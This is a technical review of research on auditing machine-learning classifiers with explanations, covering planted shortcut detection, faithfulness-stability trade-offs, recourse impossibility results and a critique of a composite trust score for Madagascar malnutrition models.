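An auditor who finds a suspicious heat map needs a similar intervention, because the explainer may be wrong. The usual test is to remove the suspected cue and see whether the model performs worse. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to diagnose the condition from the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public collections of chest X-rays when images with drains were excluded. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a related check by retraining the newsgroup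 classifier without many of its misleading words.

*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes a similar discovery in networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Researchers combined explanations with image-generating networks and found that many of the high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts. But reports like these include only the shortcuts that somebody found, so researchers have to plant defects themselves to learn how many go unnoticed.

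### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of defect and tested 15 explainers, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. To plant a shortcut, they took about 10,000 pictures of birds and dogs and put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The trained network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

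They compared each explainer's maps with an ideal map that attributes everything to the background and nothing to the animal. Thirteen of the 15 explainers scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on SSIM, the measure of image similarity used in the randomisation tests. The other two scored below 0.08. Both are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second reference map, which weights the ideal map by the explainer's own attributions for the background without the animal.

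Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers can identify the planted background. That conclusion is fair for most of them, but the second comparison is lenient because each explainer helps define the target it is scored against. One SmoothGrad variant scored 0.98 on that comparison but only 0.075 against the ideal map.

The explainers were much less useful for detecting other defects. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures hardly differed from the maps of a network trained on the correct labels (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99). The researchers also gave pictures of clothing to networks trained for other tasks. Some of the resulting maps looked much like those of a network trained on clothing, although for most explainers the maps from the two networks ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

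### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew what the defect was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help an auditor who doesn't. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

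To confirm that a model depended on the cue, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the cue, and computed

spurious score = P( prediction is now the marked class )

They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. "Faulty" and "sound" are used for the two below. With both kinds of model available, they made three comparisons by SSIM:

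- For a known cue, they compared the faulty model's map of a marked image with an ideal map showing only the cue. A high value means that the explainer exposes the cue.
- For an unknown cue, they compared the faulty and the sound model's maps of an unmarked image. A high value means that an auditor has nothing to notice.
- For false alarms, they compared the two models' maps of a marked image. A high value means that the explainer makes the sound model look faulty.

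The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. The columns headed "three explainers" cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, whose scores were nearly the same. As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Tag, three explainers | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three explainers | Blur, guided backpropagation |
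|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The explainers revealed the tag when the auditor knew about it and chose images that contained it. They did not reveal the blur even under those conditions, and across all three tasks no explainer scored above 0.35 on it. A tag occupies its own pixels, so a heat map can highlight it. A blur changes the texture of the whole background, so a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model uses the objects there or the blur. The sky and the bamboo also filled the background, but they were easy to see and name.

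The values for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. For three of the explainers, the faulty model's maps were only weakly similar to the sound model's, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers don't reveal an unknown cue. An auditor has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their pictures, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show why, because the patch wasn't in the misclassified pictures. The paper recommends tracing such errors to the training images instead.

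The 2022 study also tested two other types of explainer. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the planted cues explicitly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models didn't differ significantly. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked marked training images highly only if the auditor started from a marked test image. With all three types of explainer, the auditor had to suspect the cue before they could detect it.

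### What people concluded

Both studies also asked people to judge the models. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale. Sound models had median ratings of 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Models that relied on the background had medians of 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may behave differently in a task they know less well than dog breeds.

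The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
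| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations of the faulty model were undecided, while those who saw only its predictions were less cautious and gave it a rating of 4. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. People who saw SmoothGrad's maps didn't reject it, even when they knew what kind of defect to look for.

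### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged how the 2022 study measured success. They built two artificial explainers, one that returned pure noise and one that always returned the ideal heat map. In the known-cue comparison, the noise had an SSIM score of 0.965, nearly as high as the ideal maps at 1.000. SSIM didn't separate them in the other two comparisons either. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images would have an SSIM well under 0.1, so their rough guide to SSIM values evidently doesn't carry over to other images and settings.

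Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to name simple computer-drawn shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged from single explanations whether the remaining 30 of each were faulty or sound. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional scenes. The cues included faint noise over the whole image, which is as diffuse as a blur. On the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images of other classes without the cue, where a person could see nothing wrong.

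Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a defect that people overlook, and the cue doesn't have to be in the image. But the second classifier was trained using 70 networks with exactly the defect it was meant to detect, and an auditor who could supply those networks would already suspect the defect. The result therefore doesn't show that an auditor can find a defect nobody has thought of.

### From single heat maps to whole datasets

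More recent work relies less on looking at individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%, to check whether attributions to real concepts follow how much the model actually relies on them. Testing across these rates is stricter than comparing one faulty model with one sound one.

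*UNMASK* (2026) applies a screening test to text classifiers. For example, an auditor may suspect that the word "Posting" makes the newsgroup classifier choose the label "atheism". The auditor collects posts that contain the word but belong to the other class, and checks whether the classifier labels them "atheism" more often than posts without the word. Only cues that pass this test go on to a more resource-intensive one, in which the method generates altered texts.

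Delzer and Bender repeated the SpRAy approach on planted and natural shortcuts. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, with as few as 10 in a group that broke the usual pattern. SpRAy worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. With a watermark of varying opacity on photographs of faces, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, it produced no usable groups. These failures overstate the problem for an auditor, who only needs to notice that a shortcut exists, which is easier than sorting every image correctly. But Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and still needed extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat their better results.

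SpRAy also found possible cues that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class, and some portraits by background colour. The researchers didn't test whether the models relied on either cue.

### Missed defects and false alarms

An auditor needs two error rates:

miss rate = faulty models passed / all faulty models

false-alarm rate = sound models flagged / all sound models

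The SSIM values in the 2022 study suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. When sound models were given images with the tag, every explainer produced maps with a similarity of more than 0.4 to a map of the tag alone. On the dog pictures, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81. Guided backpropagation was the best at exposing the known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. It tends to highlight sharp edges, and a printed tag has many of them.

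A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed defects from false alarms. If half the models are faulty, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the auditor misses no defects and flags 40% of the sound models, or that it misses 40% of the defects and flags no sound models. False alarms matter more when defects are rare. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are faulty, a check with a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 75 faulty models and 90 sound ones.

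*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) provides evidence on both errors. The researchers trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which one class came with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter, and five on recordings without it. Tests on recordings without the companion sound confirmed that four of the first five had learned the shortcut. Recall for liquids, for instance, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the women's voices that had accompanied them in training. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, showed no significant change, so it counts as free of the defect.

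The method masks short segments of a recording to find the ones that most affect the classifier's output. Six AI models then describe those segments in words, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a few concepts for each class. A concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it. The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts with no prior information about what to look for. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it gave only "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to investigate by listening.

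The method named no companion sound for any of the six classifiers without a planted defect. For one of these, the applause classifier, it did list "beep" and "explosion", but the scoring didn't count such extras as false alarms. Bolaños and colleagues attribute the beeps to music cut off in the recordings, which may be another shortcut, and the explosion to a misheard burst of applause. Even if neither counts as an error, zero false alarms in six models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

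## Trading faithfulness against stability and simplicity

An explanation that reveals a planted defect is faithful in at least one respect, but auditors also want explanations to be stable and simple. These aims can conflict, for instance when the model itself reacts sharply to small changes. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) treat balancing these aims as an optimisation problem. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), gives each property a loss, a number that grows as the explanation gets worse on that property, and searches for the attributions with the lowest weighted sum of losses.

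### The weighted loss

The quantity to minimise is

total loss = λF × faithfulness loss + λR × stability loss + λS × smoothness loss + λC × complexity loss

The user chooses the weights λ. An attribution here is usually a slope, an estimate of how much the output changes per unit change in a feature, rather than a contribution as in SHAP. Smoothness requires similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, to have similar attributions within a single explanation. Faithfulness and stability each have two versions of the loss.

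| Property | Loss, summed over inputs |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (gradient matching) | squared distance between the attribution and the model's gradient |
| Faithfulness (function matching) | squared gap between the model's output and the sum of attribution × feature value |
| Stability (average) | squared distance between the attributions for each pair of inputs, with more weight on similar inputs |
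| Stability (maximum) | largest squared distance from the input's attribution to that of any other input |
| Smoothness | squared differences between the attributions of similar features |
| Complexity | sum of the absolute attributions |

Tadesse and colleagues don't fix the weights because different tasks need different properties. They cite experiments in which people checking whether a model followed rules did better with faithful explanations, and people predicting how it would behave in changed circumstances did better with stable ones. For finding bias, they cite one study that supports putting smoothness above faithfulness and another that supports putting faithfulness above simplicity, so the evidence doesn't establish which weights to use.

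### Two inputs worked by hand

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = 2x − x², and two inputs, x = 0 and x = 1. The true slopes there are 2 and 0. Let e₁ and e₂ be the attributions, and let w be the weight of stability relative to faithfulness. The total loss is

(e₁ − 2)² + e₂² + w(e₁ − e₂)²

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so e₁ − 2 + w(e₁ − e₂) = 0 and e₂ − w(e₁ − e₂) = 0. Adding the equations gives e₁ + e₂ = 2, and subtracting them gives (e₁ − e₂)(1 + 2w) = 2. The solution is therefore

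e₁ = 1 + d, e₂ = 1 − d, with d = 1 / (1 + 2w)

| w | e₁ | e₂ | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| very large | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 2 | nearly 0 |

No weight w brings both losses to zero, because the true slopes differ. But raising w from 0 to 1 removes 89% of the stability loss, while the faithfulness loss stays below half of what it is at the largest w in the table.

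With a very large w, both inputs get the average slope, and the reader can no longer see that the feature matters at one input and has no effect at the other. An explainer that returned 7 for every input would be just as stable, with a faithfulness loss of 25 + 49 = 74. A constant explanation is perfectly stable but contains no information about the model, so a stability score is only informative alongside a faithfulness score.

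### Solving for many inputs

If the user knows in advance which inputs need explanations, standard optimisation software can find the best attributions for all of them together. With only gradient matching and average stability, and with equal weight on every pair of inputs, the solution has the same form as in the two-input example:

eₙ = ḡ + (gₙ − ḡ) / (1 + 2NλR/λF)

where gₙ is the true gradient at input n, ḡ is the average gradient and N is the number of inputs. Every attribution moves the same fraction of the way from the true gradient to the average. That fraction depends on N because the stability loss adds up all pairs. If the two weights are equal, two inputs keep a fifth of their difference from the average, but 1,000 inputs keep only 1/2,001 of theirs. The same weights can therefore give a moderate compromise in one audit and nearly constant explanations in another.

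When inputs arrive one at a time, the method needs a rule that assigns an explanation to any possible input. Tadesse and colleagues estimate this rule with Gaussian process regression, which infers an unknown function from noisy observations. The observations are the model's gradients at a sample of inputs, and the regression's kernel specifies how similar the explanations of nearby inputs should be. Tadesse and colleagues prove that the most probable function approaches the minimum of the weighted loss as the sample grows.

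### Comparison with other explainers

The main experiments used formulas with three features, including cubic, sine and exponential functions, on a grid of one million inputs. Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with LIME, SmoothGrad and two methods that combine or evolve existing explanations, AGG and MOFAE. AGG, the aggregation method from *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, here averaged six explanations from SmoothGrad and LIME. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to produce a varied collection of explanations.

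They plotted faithfulness loss against stability loss. For most functions, only POE covered the whole range of best compromises, where neither loss can fall without the other rising. AGG was limited by its six components, and MOFAE left parts of the range empty. POE succeeded largely because it minimises the same losses the experiments use to score it. The results are more informative about the other explainers, particularly SmoothGrad, whose users often assume that more noise increases stability. A short calculation for one feature, with noise of standard deviation s, shows when that is true.

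| Function | True slope | SmoothGrad's attribution | With s = 1 | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3s² | adds 3 everywhere | less faithful, equally stable |
| sin x | cos x | cos x × exp(−s²/2) | multiplies by 0.61 | less faithful, more stable |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × exp(s²/2) | multiplies by 1.65 | less faithful, less stable |

Tadesse and colleagues observed the cubic and exponential patterns in their plots. But their stability loss in these experiments gave every pair of inputs equal weight, even pairs at opposite ends of the grid, so an explainer can do badly on this measure and still be stable under small noise, which is what most audits test.

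The weights also affect which feature appears most important. On a cubic function, POE's explanations at three different weights had agreement scores of 0.78 to 0.85 for the top feature. SmoothGrad's scores across four noise levels were 0.68 to 0.80. A developer who sets the weights can therefore influence which feature a reader sees as the main reason, so an audit report should state the weights.

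POE took almost no measurable time per setting on small problems, compared with 0.13 seconds for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. It slows down on large inputs such as images, but Tadesse and colleagues tested it on ten ImageNet pictures with a network of about 25.6 million parameters. In that test, the other explainers' results clustered in a small part of the range of trade-offs.

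They state that no explanation can do best on all four properties unless the model is linear, but even a linear model doesn't guarantee this. The loan model has slopes of 0.5, −0.8 and 2 for every applicant, so an explanation that reports them has no faithfulness loss and no stability loss. Its complexity loss is 0.5 + 0.8 + 2 = 3.3, and only an explanation of all zeros would have none. With equal weights on faithfulness and complexity, minimizing the total loss moves each slope 0.5 closer to zero, which gives 0, −0.3 and 1.5 and drops income from the explanation even though the lender uses it.

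### Recourse that can't vary smoothly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study explanations that guide recourse, the changes a person can make to get a better decision. They assume that a person can change their input by at most a distance δ. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that would satisfy the person whenever such a change is within reach. They define robustness as continuity, so a tiny change in the input never makes the attribution jump.

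Their theorem requires three further assumptions:

- The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- At least one change of output would satisfy a person who isn't satisfied already.
- The possible inputs include a line segment longer than δ along which people may move.

Under these assumptions there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

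The function f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose everyone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving right works for anyone at −0.75 or above, since (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4. By symmetry, moving left works for anyone at 0.75 or below. The attribution must be negative for people below −0.75, who can only succeed by moving left, and positive for people above 0.75, who can only succeed by moving right. If the attribution changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between these points. Everyone in that range can succeed, so a person with an attribution of zero has recourse that the attribution fails to provide.

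SmoothGrad's attribution for this function is 2x, so it fails only at x = 0. Integrated Gradients fails over a wider range of inputs for f(x) = exp(−x²). A person who wants a lower output should move away from the peak at zero, but with a baseline of zero the attribution is f(x) − 1. This is negative everywhere except at the peak, so it directs everyone to the right of the peak back towards it. Counterfactual explanations, which name the nearest input with the desired outcome, provide recourse but can change abruptly. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on either side of its centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

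Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example, based on one researcher's trouble with a photograph for a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a portrait if the squared difference in brightness between person and background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help, but the gradient is zero. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps that didn't show how to fix it.

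The theorem doesn't apply to models whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. For these models, the change needed to reach the nearest accepted input provides recourse and varies continuously with the input. The loan model meets this condition, and every rejected applicant is advised to earn more, owe less and stay in the job longer. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of possible directions instead of one. Where only one is possible, they would put recourse before robustness.

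### Stability where the output jumps

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove a related result for a new stability metric, the Explanation Reliability Index:

index = 1 / (1 + drift)

The drift is the average distance between an explanation and its counterparts after a small change. Depending on the version of the index, the change may be to the noise in the input, redundant features, the model's training checkpoint, the mix of inputs, or the step in a time series. An index of 1 means the explanation did not change. In the loan example, the average sensitivity to a small change in income was 0.5, so the index is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even though the explanation was exactly right. If the lender multiplied all scores by ten, the drift would be 5 and the index 0.17, unless the auditor first normalised the attributions.

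Despite its name, the index measures only stability. To show this, Sengupta and colleagues compared it with a measure of usefulness, the R² of a prediction based on each explainer's top-ranked features.

| Explainer | Index over time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Attribution based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

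The two explainers with perfect stability were the least useful. Random attributions could also score well on stability. On forecasts of Norwegian electricity demand, they drifted only 0.006 over time, compared with 0.88 for SHAP and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients, though they drifted far more than either under input noise. The published figures also need care because one drift value is negative, which is impossible for a distance, and the best-scoring method is the researchers' own, with a drift of zero by construction. For the index's optional combined form, which averages its versions, Sengupta and colleagues advise reporting the lowest score next to the average so that the average can't hide a severe failure.

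Their impossibility result excludes constant explanations by requiring local faithfulness. For some positive number c and all inputs z near x,

distance between the explanations of x and z ≥ c × |f(x) − f(z)|

Suppose the output jumps at x, so that some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least a fixed amount h. The explanations of these inputs must then differ from the explanation of x by at least c × h, however close they are to x, so the explanation isn't stable at x.

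The lender's decision has such a jump, from 1 (approval) to 0 (rejection), as an applicant's score falls just below 58. SHAP satisfies the condition because of completeness, which requires the absolute changes in the attributions to add up to at least 1 when the output falls by 1, however similar the two applicants are.

The condition is too strict as a general definition of faithfulness. A linear model's slopes stay the same while its output changes, so an explanation that reports them correctly fails the condition. Sengupta and colleagues use that explanation elsewhere as an example of perfect stability. Their theorem therefore covers only explanations that change with the output, not all faithful explanations. They suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the jumps. Bhatt and colleagues' rule of counting only neighbours with the same output has much the same effect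 for a yes-or-no decision.

### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the most general of the three results. Rao treats an explanation as a function that people can use in place of the model to predict its outputs, like the sum of curves in Selbæk and Hammer's metric. A function's complexity here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, the two must differ on at least one input.

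The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's short program would also compute the model. But the model's shortest program is longer than the explanation's.

The theorem assumes very little about the model or the explanation, but an auditor can't easily tell when it applies. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a model's size is a poor measure of it. A network with millions of parameters might compute only the loan formula, in which case the formula would be a perfect explanation. The theorem also doesn't show how often the explanation and the model disagree, or by how much.

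*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on Rao's work, replies that all the disagreements may fall on inputs that never occur in use. A model that classifies retinal scans might behave in complicated ways only for combinations of measurements that no eye can have. A simpler explanation could then match it on every real scan. Rao's own definitions make room for this reply, because they separate two kinds of error:

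worst-case error = largest difference between explanation and model over all possible inputs

expected error = average difference over the inputs that occur in use

An explanation simpler than the model can have an expected error of zero, although Rao argues that this error, too, must be above zero. Suppose a lender's software uses the loan formula for real applicants and a long list of arbitrary scores for applicants with negative incomes. The formula alone is much simpler than the software. Its expected error is zero as long as nobody with a negative income applies, but its worst-case error is large.

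A claim of faithfulness therefore has to specify the inputs it covers. Suppose an explanation matches the model for 999 of every 1,000 applicants and is 10 points off for the remaining one. Its expected error is 0.01 points. If the lender enters a new market where one applicant in five is like that one, the expected error rises to 2 points, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. *The Explainability Trilemma* recommends recording the expected inputs as part of the claim and monitoring for shifts, such as a new group of patients, a new sensor, or an adversary who seeks out inputs where the explanation and the model disagree. Even inputs that never occur in use can affect an explainer such as LIME, which queries the model on altered copies of an input that may be invalid.

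Explanations of single predictions are less constrained because they only need to match the model near one input. For example, if the model's slope is never steeper than 2, its output can change by at most 0.2 within a distance of 0.1. An explanation that just repeats the model's output at the central input is therefore accurate to within 0.2 throughout that neighbourhood. But it doesn't show which features matter, so low error near an input isn't enough to make an explanation useful.

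### Unavoidable conflicts and choices of metric

Some of these conflicts come from the model and the task. Advice can't vary continuously between groups of people who need to move in opposite directions. A short formula can't reproduce a more complex model on every input. An explanation that reports the model's slopes has to change wherever they change, and a better explainer won't remove that instability.

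Other conflicts disappear if the auditor defines faithfulness differently or explains a different output. In the two-input example, the attributions (1, 1) have a faithfulness loss of 2 under gradient matching. Under function matching their loss is 0, because multiplying them by the inputs gives the model's outputs (1 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1). They are also perfectly stable, so faithfulness and stability no longer conflict. However, function matching is a weaker test, since any attribution fits the input x = 0. Similarly, the jump in the loan example disappears if the auditor explains the score instead of the decision.

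The choice of complexity metric also matters. Halving every attribution halves the sum of absolute values, so POE can reduce its complexity loss by understating the effects. The entropy measure that Bhatt and colleagues use would not change, because each feature's share of the total stays the same. Under either measure, though, an explanation that includes one feature is simpler than one that includes three, and it omits two features if the model uses all three.

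After fixing the definitions, an auditor can use the weighted loss to separate an explainer's faults from the model's constraints. Suppose an explainer returns attributions of 2.5 and 1.5 for the two inputs with slopes 2 and 0. Its faithfulness loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 and its stability loss is 1. Attributions of 1.5 and 0.5 are equally stable, but their faithfulness loss is only 0.5, the lowest possible at that level of stability. The model's changing slope therefore accounts for 0.5 of the original faithfulness loss, and a better explainer could have avoided the other 2.

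## One trust score for food-security models in Madagascar

Tadesse and colleagues' weighted loss keeps faithfulness and stability as separate terms, whereas a composite score averages several metrics into one number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, built a composite called the Trust Score and used it to audit models that classify chronic malnutrition in Madagascar. In an earlier study of the country's 23 regions, they had noticed that explanations often differed for nearly identical inputs, and that SHAP and LIME ranked the features differently.

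### The data and the models

The data come from government reports for 2010 to 2023. After preprocessing, there were 253 records with 83 features on climate, farming, prices, income, nutrition and population. Each record belongs to one of four classes: Acceptable (3 records), Precarious (85), Alarming (114) or Critical (51).

The researchers trained three classifiers on 208 records and kept 45 for testing. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Another was XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The third was a small neural network. The researchers also trained a regularised version of each, which is restricted in how closely it can fit the training data.

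They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, averaged over the classes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All three original models scored above 0.99. After regularisation, the forest and XGBoost remained above 0.99, while the network fell to 0.888.

Scores this high on so few records are suspicious. A random split can put records from the same region in successive years into both the training and test sets, so a model may do well by recognising the region. The features also include child stunting rates, the standard measure of chronic malnutrition, so one input may nearly reveal the class. Ralinirina and colleagues discuss overfitting but think the classes may also be easy to separate. Cross-validation couldn't resolve this because there were only three Acceptable records, so only three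 of the five folds contained every class. Splitting the data by region, or retraining without the nutrition features, would have been more informative.

### The formulas

The audit covered 30 test records. For stability, the auditor adds random noise to a record ten times, explains each noisy copy, and rescales every attribution so that its parts sum to 1. Then

R = 1 − average of JSD( a(x), a(x + noise) )

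JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no feature in common.

The other half of the score, which the paper calls fidelity, is an ablation test. The auditor replaces the k highest-ranked features with their averages and computes

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

F is the mean of F_k for k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82, and the Trust Score is

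T = 0.5R + 0.5F

The formula treats f(x) as a single number, but a classifier with four classes produces four probabilities, and the paper doesn't specify which one it uses. The noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1 for every feature, but the listed preprocessing steps don't include putting the features on a common scale. Without that step, noise of 0.1 would be trivial for a population count and large for a literacy rate between 0 and 1.

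### The published scores

In the table, the mean F is the average of the five published values for each pair of model and explainer.

| Model and explainer | R | Mean F | T | T, regularised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.835 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.771 |
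| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.807 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.687 |

The paper gives narrow 95% confidence intervals, such as 0.845 to 0.851 for the forest with SHAP. They come from ten bootstrap resamples, far too few to locate the outer 2.5% at each end of a distribution.

The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the score, is that TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree-based models) gave every feature an attribution of zero for some records that XGBoost classified with near certainty. A nutrition officer could not have learned from these explanations why the model had put a region in its class, although the model's AUC was 0.992. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that a near-perfect AUC doesn't guarantee trustworthy explanations, and one such model is enough to prove this. They don't report how many of the 30 records had empty explanations.

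Their account of the zeros is less convincing. They say that no feature matters because the model is already confident in its prediction. But SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so if they are all zero, the two outputs are equal, which is hard to reconcile with a confident prediction for an unusual record. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeSHAP produces a separate set of values for each class, so the zeros may belong to a class whose score hardly varies. They could also come from a programming error. The software has an optional check that the values add up correctly, and an auditor who finds an all-zero explanation should run it first.

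### The direction of the fidelity score

The paper describes an F near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the printed formula gives the opposite result. If removing the features changes nothing, the fraction is zero and F is 1.

In the loan example, the applicant's score is 60. Setting income to its average lowers the score by 10, so F = 1 − 10/60 = 0.83. Setting years in the job to its average lowers the score by 2, so F = 0.97. An explainer that named a feature the lender ignores would get a perfect score of 1.

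The usual ablation score is interpreted in the opposite direction from F. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) treat a larger average fall in the output as better when they measure comprehensiveness. The formula for F would suit sufficiency, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists alongside comprehensiveness, because a smaller change is better when only the top features remain.

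The slip affects the scores as well as the wording, because the published scores follow the printed formula. For the forest with SHAP, the formula gives (0.902 + 0.798)/2 = 0.850, which matches the paper. F also falls as the auditor removes more features, as expected if F is one minus the change.

The next table is a recalculation from the published figures and does not appear in the paper. It replaces F with 1 − F, so that a larger change in the prediction gives a higher score.

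| Model and explainer | Published rank | 1 − mean F | Recalculated T | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 3 | 0.380 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 1 | 0.202 | 0.55 | 2 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 6 | 0.379 | 0.52 | 3 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 5 | 0.236 | 0.47 | 4 |
| Random forest, LIME | 4 | 0.187 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Neural network, LIME | 2 | 0.115 | 0.43 | 6 |

XGBoost with SHAP, the pair with the empty explanations, moves from third to first, and the neural network with LIME drops from second to last. Regularisation raised all six published scores, but after the correction it lowers three of them by 0.02 to 0.06 and barely changes the other three.

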